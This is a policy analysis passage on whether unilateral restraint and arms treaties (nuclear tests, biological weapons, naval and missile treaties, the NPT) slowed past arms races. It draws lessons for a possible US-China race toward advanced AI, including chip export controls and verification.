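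Each country gave up little at first by stopping tests, because each had new results to study and all three governments faced public alarm about radioactive fallout. They gave up more as their weapons designers ran out of data. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

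Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet scientists in July 1961 to prepare new tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb the next day. It had carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviets started, and atmospheric tests the following April.

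Khrushchev had several reasons to resume nuclear testing. He was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, his missile force was far smaller than America's, and the French tests gave him an excuse. Preparing in advance also gave the Soviet Union a head start that an unprepared rival could not quickly match. The moratorium shows that rivals can both refrain from testing for almost three years without a treaty, but also that one can plan to resume while the other is still complying.

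### Kennedy's speech

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States gave up very little by this promise, since its last atmospheric test was seven months earlier and it could continue testing underground.

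Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, and within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline later that month, and in August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy Experiment" and saw it as a trial of the kind of step-by-step conciliation that Osgood had proposed.

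The Belfer Center notes that the exchange continued after Kennedy's death, with matching cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for bombs. President Johnson and Khrushchev announced the production cuts on the same day in April 1964. These events are hard to reconcile with the claim by Trachtenberg and colleagues, who say they found no evidence that American restraint leads others to hold back.

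It is harder to say how much the speech caused. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and both governments had been discussing a test ban for years. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and had reason to want calmer relations with the West. He may mainly have learned from the speech that Kennedy was ready to conclude an agreement both of them wanted.

The thaw did not stop the missile race either. Wohlstetter cites official figures showing that Soviet intercontinental launchers rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. Kennedy's government had already slowed the thaw late in 1963, Etzioni thought, because West Germany was objecting, an election was approaching, and Western publics were beginning to expect more than the government wanted to give.

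### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. This did little to weaken it militarily, because biological weapons were unpredictable and its nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

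The Soviet Union's public reply was encouraging. In 1971 it dropped its insistence on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological ones. But it secretly began a major expansion of its biological weapons programme. By the mid-1970s it had created Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of civilian research. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

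The secret Soviet programme is the strongest historical case for the view that rivals exploit restraint. The United States had given up a weapon, the Soviet Union had promised to do the same, and nobody could check whether it had. Once the Americans had stopped, a secret programme also offered the Soviets a monopoly, which fits Wohlstetter's argument that one side's inaction can tempt the other to act.

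The Soviets also had other motives, however. Their biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s, and leading scientists were now telling the government that genetic engineering would make much better weapons possible. Many who worked on the programme believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that the FBI may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass false reports of a continuing American programme to Soviet intelligence. If he was right, the FBI was undermining a signal that another part of the American government had sent.

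The deception also harmed the United States less than it could have. The Soviet programme endangered many people, but it gave Moscow no way to defeat a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A state that gave up superintelligence and was deceived in the same way could lose far more.

### Gorbachev's one-sided steps

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said he would extend the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined in. The United States did not join, but he extended the halt several times anyway. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a halt of more than 18 months during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

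President Reagan's government gave three main reasons for refusing to stop nuclear testing when the Soviets did. It said that the Soviets had finished a busy series of tests before stopping, that neither side could reliably detect small explosions, and that the United States had to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons. The government was also developing new warheads and researching a missile defense that might use nuclear explosions. Better evidence of Soviet sincerity would have answered at most some of these objections, because the government wanted the tests for its own purposes.

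The moratorium had more effect on other Americans, among whom it strengthened the case for limiting tests. In 1986, the Soviets let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near their main test site, which helped answer the objection about detection. That August, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest tests, though it later gave way in negotiations with the Senate and the White House.

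In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union west of the Urals. These were the forces that could carry out the sudden armored attack NATO had feared for decades.

Western governments could observe the Soviet tank withdrawals. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet military spending fell by 4 to 5 percent in 1989 and that arms production also fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cut Military Spending, Look Inward, Pentagon Finds* (1990). In May 1989, about six months after Gorbachev's speech, President George H. W. Bush proposed that both superpowers reduce their troops in Europe to 275,000 each. NATO also put off a decision on replacing its short-range nuclear missiles.

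Gorbachev needed the money for a failing economy, so he might have made the cuts even if he had expected nothing in return. American defense spending had already been falling in real terms since the mid-1980s because of budget deficits. By the end of 1989, communist governments were collapsing across Eastern Europe, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of his speech on later Western cuts from the effect of the collapse.

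### The paired withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships, end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers and cancel two programmes for mobile long-range missiles. He asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for it to agree.

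Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Each side took thousands of weapons out of service. By May 1992, Russia had collected the short-range weapons that the Soviet Union had kept in the other republics. The test halt also had more support in Washington than the 1985 halt, and Congress imposed an American moratorium in autumn 1992.

The two governments shared a strong interest in keeping track of the small nuclear weapons scattered across Soviet territory, because hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August and the Soviet Union was breaking apart. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose, since many of the shells and missiles had such short ranges that they could reach only countries that were no longer enemies. Bush therefore lost fairly little military capability by giving up a large number of weapons.

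Neither side arranged inspections. This helped them act within days, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that Russia destroyed everything it promised to.

### Why some steps succeeded

The cases differ in what each step cost, whether the rival could see it, and how much the rival already wanted the same thing.

| Step | Cost to the sender | Could the rival see it? | What the rival already wanted | Rival's reply |
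|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low at first | Mostly | Relief from public anger over fallout, after its own tests | Joined after seven months; the halt collapsed in 1961 |
| Kennedy's speech, 1963 | Very low | Yes | A test ban and calmer relations | Welcomed it within days |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Low | No | Better biological weapons | Signed a ban after about two years, but secretly expanded its programme |
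| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Moderate | Mostly | To continue testing | None from the government |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High | Yes | Fewer Soviet tanks and lower spending | Proposed joint cuts after about six months |
| American nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Moderate | Partly | Tighter control of its own weapons | Matched many of them in eight days |

The United States could observe most of Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing but kept testing, so seeing a rival's restraint was not enough to make a state reciprocate. It may not have been essential either, because the withdrawals of 1991 went ahead without inspections. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state that wants to cheat can do so when neither side can see what the other is doing.

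Larger sacrifices did not reliably draw a better response, contrary to what signalling theory might lead us to expect. Kennedy gave up almost nothing and got a reply within days, while Gorbachev gave up 18 months of tests and got no reply. A small step may be enough when both governments want to stop and are only waiting for a sign that the other is ready. The size of the sacrifice mattered more in 1988, because many Western officials still doubted Soviet intentions and withdrawing tanks would have made an attack harder.

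The explanation that best fits the results is what the rival already wanted. But it is easy to decide afterwards that a state which responded must have wanted to. There is some independent evidence of what rivals wanted, since Moscow and Washington had been negotiating over tests long before June 1963, and the Reagan government said openly that it wanted to keep testing. This evidence suggests that restraint works better for starting something both sides want than for changing what a determined rival wants.

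A rival's domestic politics can override the effect of a state's build-up or restraint. Khrushchev broke the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 but responded warmly to Kennedy in 1963, when the balance of pressures on him was different. His colleagues removed him in October 1964, less than a year after Kennedy's death, so neither leader who had exchanged concessions was still in power.

### Cases that nobody remembers

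These cases are a biased sample. People remember Kennedy's speech for the thaw that followed and Nixon's renunciation for the deception, while less dramatic failures get less attention. In January 1960, Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million people, about a third. The United States did not follow, and Khrushchev suspended the cut during the Berlin crisis of 1961. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and got no obvious concession in return, though he was also developing cruise missiles that could do part of the bomber's job.

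Successful restraint can also go unrecorded. If one state decides not to develop a weapon and its rival therefore never starts, there may be no speech, treaty or scandal to study.

With so few cases, the results could also be due to chance. Rivals responded in kind to four of the six steps in the table, at least for a time. Suppose restraint had no effect, but rivals happened to make similar cuts for their own reasons half the time. There would then be about a 34 percent chance of seeing at least four apparent successes in six cases. If such coincidences happened only a third of the time, the chance would be 10 percent.

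Governments also tend to give up weapons they no longer need much. Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, Kennedy could test underground, and Bush was withdrawing shells that had lost most of their targets. Gorbachev's troop cuts were a larger sacrifice, but he could not easily afford the troops. None of the six cases involved a state stopping just short of an overwhelming advantage in the hope that its rival would stop too.

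## Whether arms treaties slowed the races they covered

Compliance with an arms treaty does not show that the treaty slowed a race, because a state that never wanted more than the limit would comply without changing its plans. To know whether a treaty slowed a race, we would have to know what each side would have built without it, which nobody can observe. The best clues are what governments were building before they signed, what their officials expected if the talks failed, and what they did once the limits ended.

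### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and Britain felt it had to keep up. Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when it was almost a third of government spending, according to the naval historian John Maurer in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest).

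In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. He offered to give up 30 American ships, half of them planned or under construction. The Five-Power Treaty followed in February 1922. In *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the analyst Michael Krepon reports how much capital-ship tonnage each main power gave up.

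| | Tons allowed | Tons given up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 500,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 415,000 |

France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength, which its planners considered the minimum for winning a war close to home. It accepted 60 percent after the others agreed to ban further fortification of Pacific islands, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

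In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) argues that treaties like this only ratify what governments have already decided. Costlow is a former Pentagon official at a think tank sceptical of arms control, but he has good evidence. Since 1919, Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to cut spending. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that Japan could not build its planned fleet and said he wanted to scrap the plan.

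But none of the three governments had decided to stop alone. President Harding said privately that the United States would race if the others refused to agree. Japanese naval officials told Katō during the talks that if the conference broke up, a much fiercer shipbuilding race would follow and Japan could not win it. British ministers feared the same. At most, each government had decided that it would like to stop if the others did, which is a state's preference in an assurance game. The treaty gave each government enough confidence in the others to act on that preference.

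Harding may have been bluffing, since Congress had largely forced him to call the conference. But his rivals believed him, and Costlow himself stresses that American shipbuilding led Britain and Japan to negotiate. The treaty's success was therefore due to pressure as well as agreement.

The tonnage in the table overstates the treaty's effect, because some of the old ships were due to retire anyway. The US Navy's planning board had wanted ceilings about twice as high as those Hughes proposed, according to a history from Kansas State University, but Congress would probably not have paid for a fleet that large. A fair guess is that the treaty stopped much of the construction then under way, but that most of the extra ships the admirals wanted would not have been built even without it.

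Some of the competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Talks on cruisers failed in 1927. By April 1930, Britain had 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan had 12 and the United States was planning 23, according to figures the British navy minister gave Parliament (Hansard 1930). A second treaty, signed in London that year, limited Britain to 15 of these cruisers, Japan to 12 and the United States to 18.

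Navies also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the 1922 treaty allowed. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, think this encouraged the rise of the carrier, which mattered more than the battleship in the Second World War.

Krepon is too harsh in calling the ten-year building holiday a fiction because of the shift to cruisers. A cruiser was much smaller than a battleship and could not do the same job. Japan's naval spending also fell by roughly half in the three years after the conference, so the new ships did not use up all the money the treaty had saved.

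The Washington Naval Treaty did not make Japan's navy friendlier to the United States. Navy planners began to treat war with the United States as inevitable at about the time Japan signed. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and on 15 January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Six weeks later, rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, who had been prime minister when Japan signed and had since resisted higher military spending as finance minister. Japan then secretly built the largest battleships in the world.

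Costlow also blames the treaty for American weakness in 1941, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that a later agreement might scrap. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty for the United States, blamed Congress, the president and the public, rather than the treaty, for holding back construction. American plans in 1936 lend him some support. They would not have brought the navy up to its permitted strength until 1942, so the treaty's limits themselves were not constraining it.

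Costlow's two criticisms also conflict. If the prospect of further treaties persuaded Congress to build less, then arms control changed the government's decisions rather than only recording them.

### Missiles and missile defenses

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launch tubes on submarines. But it did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads each missile could carry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

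The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to the freeze, because it had not added any strategic missiles since 1967. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 intercontinental missiles a year, according to a history of the talks on the Federation of American Scientists website. At that rate, it would have had about 1,000 more by the time the freeze expired. That figure probably overstates the agreement's effect, because the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in land-based missiles and was about to start putting several warheads on each one, which made extra silos less useful.

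The freeze did nothing to stop either side from putting more warheads on its missiles. By the late 1970s, the United States had put three separately aimed warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. This raised the number of separate targets those missiles could hit from 1,046 to about 6,600. The Soviet Union first tested multiple warheads in 1973 and soon deployed them too. The freeze did not cause this buildup, since Washington had chosen multiple warheads years earlier.

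The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). In 1974, the two countries cut this to one site each. Before the treaty, President Nixon's government had planned up to 12 sites.

The United States opened its one missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. The treaty allowed only 100 interceptors, which could not stop an attack by thousands of warheads, so the site was hardly worth running. Its closure therefore does not prove that Americans never really wanted missile defenses.

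It is also hard to say what the American government wanted from the ABM Treaty in 1972. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the treaty to show that policymakers often pursue several goals in the same agreement. The claim that a treaty merely records a state's intentions is true only if the state had settled on some.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so we can see what each side did without it. It eventually deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. This was fewer than the treaty allowed at one site, but they were meant to defend the whole country, which the treaty prohibited. In 2018, President Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as Russia's response. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) finds this explanation believable because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two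 years after the American withdrawal.

Two years is very little time to create a new weapon, though. Soviet engineers had worked on gliders in the 1980s, when President Reagan was promoting an earlier missile defense, so the withdrawal may have revived an old programme more than it started a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* points out that Russia also stayed in START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, even though the Soviet Union had said it would leave if the United States violated the ABM Treaty.

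The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), where Costlow works, concludes that American missile defenses have not started arms races and that American restraint on defenses has not stopped rivals from building offensive missiles. The second conclusion is right about the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both added warheads despite the limits on defenses. The first is harder to accept, given how much Soviet missile defenses had influenced the American decision on multiple warheads.

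### Missiles in Europe

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and monitored the gates of one missile plant in the other country until 2001.

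Costlow cites this treaty as another case of politics coming first, since Reagan's position hardly changed between 1983 and 1987 and the real change was Gorbachev. Gorbachev did later cut his forces in Europe without a treaty, but he needed an agreement to get rid of the new American missiles there, some of which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. Reagan's government was not going to remove them without something in return. Even if Gorbachev had already decided to cut, the treaty produced American cuts that would probably not have happened otherwise.

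In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia said the missile's range was below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometers, and that American missile defense launchers in Eastern Europe could fire banned missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so neither government could use them to settle the dispute. In January 2019, Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, but American officials did not attend because seeing a canister could not prove the missile's range.

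The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The speed of the test suggests that the treaty had constrained the United States until the end, while it had stopped constraining Russia some years before. American commanders wanted such missiles partly because of China, which had never joined the treaty. In 2017, the head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty had China been a party to it.

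### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. They had until February 2018 to comply, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments declared these numbers of warheads:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
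| September 2016 | 1,367 | 1,796 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Russia was already below New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads when the treaty began, which is consistent with the sceptical view that the treaty did not constrain it. But its count then rose well above the limit and fell back below it before the deadline. Part of the fall may have come from retiring old missiles. In September 2022, Russia was exactly one warhead below the limit, which would be an odd coincidence if the limit had no effect on how many it deployed.

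The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but inspectors could no longer check.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

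The six months passed without a new agreement. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva told state media that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. He has an obvious interest in blaming the United States. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

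Ten months is too short to tell whether a new race has begun. Either country could add warheads from storage fairly quickly, but new missiles and submarines take years to build. Without inspections or data exchanges, each will also be less sure of what the other is doing and may prepare for a larger threat than exists.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Statistical analysis is of little use for treaties with two or five members, but the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers nearly every country. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Only North Korea has left. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

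A good record like this could come entirely from which countries joined. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join the treaty, while the other 20 want them and stay out. If two of those 20 start a weapons programme each year, the annual rate is 10 percent for outsiders and zero for members, even though the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour.

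In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the NPT and those that did not. They estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying the treaty in each year from its known characteristics, then compared members with non-members that looked similar, including in that likelihood. In the matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue them, compared with 11 percent of the members.

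This is a large effect, and the evidence for it is better than that in most earlier work. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. But matching can only use what researchers can measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* objects that governments that want nuclear weapons have strong reasons to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different intentions. Weapons programmes are also few and secret, and their dates are uncertain, so reclassifying one or two could change the results.

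Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. A weaker one could account for part of it. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say exactly by how much.

A later study, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes, found that the treaty and the rules around it discourage countries from starting a weapons programme but make those that already have one less likely to give it up. This may be because only the most determined governments persist under that much pressure. If the finding is right, agreements are much more useful before a programme starts.

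### More than a record of decisions

Sceptics are right that no treaty in these cases forced a great power to give up something it was determined to have. Japan left the naval treaties when it wanted a bigger navy, and Russia built a banned missile. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy, thought that arms races express political conflicts, which would explain why a treaty can't end a race while the conflict lasts.

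A state's intentions usually depend on what it expects other states to do, and a treaty can change those expectations. The best evidence comes from Japan's naval officials in 1921, who, while they could still choose, wrote down what they thought would happen without an agreement. Without one, they would have kept racing a country they were sure they couldn't beat.

Treaties can also strengthen one side of an argument at home. Takahashi used the Washington agreement to justify lower military spending and more money for education and infrastructure, but the agreement also gave his opponents a grievance. On the day Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio, Admiral Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. The treaty's supporters mostly got their way for over a decade before they lost. A state that wants an agreement to last therefore has an interest in terms that the agreement's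 supporters in the rival state can defend.

Third, treaties can give each side information about the other's forces. Without New START's inspections and data exchanges, American planners would have had to estimate how many warheads each Russian missile carried, and would probably have guessed high to be safe. An agreement that lets each side count the other's warheads can prevent a build-up against weapons that do not exist, even if its limits are too loose to force any cuts.

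### Where the competition went

Each of the four cases left something out, and the competition continued there.

| Limit | What continued or grew | When a later treaty limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | Large cruisers, submarines | 1930 |
| Missile launchers (1972) | Warheads on each missile | 1991 |
| Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft; China's ground-launched missiles | Never |
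| Deployed strategic warheads (2011) | Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons; China's arsenal | Never |

A treaty did not necessarily cause the growth in the second column. Costlow suggests that New START may have pushed Russia towards intermediate-range missiles, but the US director of national intelligence said in 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing its banned missile by the mid-2000s, several years before New START. Missiles with multiple warheads also came before the launcher freeze.

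This matters more when the substitute is good. Cruisers were a poor substitute for battleships, while extra warheads were an excellent substitute for extra missiles. Suppose a treaty stops a state from spending $10 billion on battleships. If the state spends half of that on cruisers that are 30 percent as useful per dollar, its rival still escapes 85 percent of the threat the battleships would have posed. If it spends all $10 billion on something twice as useful per dollar as battleships, the rival would have been better off without the treaty.

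Countries outside an agreement can also undo it. The Quincy Institute notes that China usually stayed out of nuclear agreements, but its forces were too small to disturb the limits Washington and Moscow had agreed to. American officials are no longer willing to assume this.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

All four treaties limited objects that one country could count from a distance or during a short visit. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted this way, and that even developers' own tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues broadly agree, according to its editors, that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI. One of them, Miles Brundage, still wants baseline standards and verification, so the contributors disagree more about what kind of rules to have than about whether to have any.

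Katzke and Futerman rely on the obvious reply that AI chips and the data centers that house them are physical objects. But a limit on chips would have the same weakness as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, because a state could still get more out of the ones it had. The United States took most of a decade to increase the number of warheads on its 1,046 launchers sixfold, whereas the estimates that IFP cites imply that better software increases what the same chips can do tenfold every year. Better software would also be a closer substitute for more chips than extra warheads were for more missiles, and it would be much harder to detect.

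A chip limit could still slow a race in which states would otherwise gain both more chips and better software. But negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict the research that lets developers do more with the same chips. They would also have to work much faster than earlier arms negotiators, who took eight years to deal with cruisers and 19 with missiles carrying multiple warheads.

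Besides helping with inspections, advanced AI might let states make promises they could not break, as Rendall and colleagues mention. But states most need an agreement before such systems can be trusted.

A second difference is that AI is developed by private companies with millions of customers. In 1922, governments could stop the battleship race by cancelling their own orders, because nobody else was buying battleships. To stop an AI race, a government would have to restrict what companies may sell or develop. The companies would probably oppose this, because they would lose a large part of their business.

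The naval treaties are a better guide here than the nuclear ones, because private shipyards did have money at stake. Three American shipbuilding companies paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the 1927 cruiser talks, and the Senate later investigated. The talks had bigger problems than Shearer, including a dispute between Britain and the United States over how many cruisers each needed. Three years later, after the stock market crash had made new ships harder to afford, the same governments reached an agreement. AI companies are far richer than those shipyards, and their products are much more useful in peacetime, so a government would find it harder to overrule them.

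The findings on the NPT suggest that timing also matters. The United States and China already have large AI industries, and an agreement is unlikely to make either give those up. It has a better chance with something neither has built yet, such as a system that improves itself without human involvement. Even then, each would worry about countries that hadn't signed. The 1930 naval treaty dealt with this through an escalator clause, which let a member exceed its limits if an outsider's construction threatened it. A similar clause could make an AI agreement easier to sign, but it would also give any member that wanted to race again a legal way to do so.

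## How the United States and China have answered each other's moves on AI

Since October 2022, the United States and China have each repeatedly taken steps on AI that the other could match, retaliate against or ignore. It is hard to tell whether one step caused another, because neither government publishes its reasoning, and a reply that arrives within days may have taken months to prepare. The most useful cases are those where officials said what they were reacting to, or overruled people who wanted to do something else.

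### What China wants from AI

American restraint can slow a Chinese race to superintelligence only if China is racing, and the Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to wide use. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" plan to spread AI through research, industry, consumer goods and public services. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no target for building AGI. When Xi Jinping led a meeting of senior Communist Party leaders on AI that April, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

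There are some signs of larger ambitions in China. In 2023, the party leadership told officials to pay attention to AGI, although the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has set out a path to superintelligence.

Spending levels suggest that China's government has not fully backed the country's AI companies. Alibaba's spending of $53 billion over three years averages about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI. A government determined to build superintelligence first would probably try to close a gap that large. But Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want, so their low spending is partly due to American policy and not only to modest aims.

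The most likely reading is that the Chinese government wants AI to be widely used, while a few Chinese companies want to build superintelligence and the government lets them try. If so, fear of America is not the main reason for China's AI programme, and American restraint would leave most of it unchanged. Restraint could still affect whether Beijing decides to back the companies' efforts to build superintelligence.

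Chinese developers are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since 2023 Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match the best American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. IFP's more recent estimate is about eight months. The shrinking performance gap that Abiri reports does not necessarily mean that China is catching up, because a gap in scores can shrink while the delay stays constant. Suppose the best American model scores 60 percent on a test, then 80, 90 and 95 at seven-month intervals, and the best Chinese model always matches the previous score. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then to 5, although China is still seven months behind.

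### Chip controls and China's replies

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

| Date | American move | Chinese step that followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | A complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | Banned the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | Export permits for graphite, three days later |
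| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need | A ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the next day |
| July 2025 | Let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, blocked since April | Regulators questioned Nvidia about security and discouraged purchases |
| September 2025 | Extended controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Much wider controls on rare earths, ten days later |
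| November 2025 | Suspended the September rule for a year | Suspended the new rare-earth controls for a year |
| December 2025 | Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 | Few orders |

The ban of December 2024 is the clearest reaction, because China announced it a day after the American rule and aimed it only at the United States. Officials must have prepared it earlier, but they could have planned it as retaliation and waited for an occasion to use it. The rare-earth controls of 2025 had more than one cause. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) describes them as a response to American tariffs. These replies penalized the United States for its policies but did not make Chinese AI development faster or less careful.

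After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, each side suspended its newest controls. This is the only case in the table where one side answered a concession with an equal one. It was a bargain with stated terms, and each government could see at once whether the other had kept its side.

One-sided loosening of export controls did much worse. When Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that the remark insulted some Chinese officials and helped turn them against the chip. A state that wants credit for a concession should probably not present it as a way to make its rival dependent.

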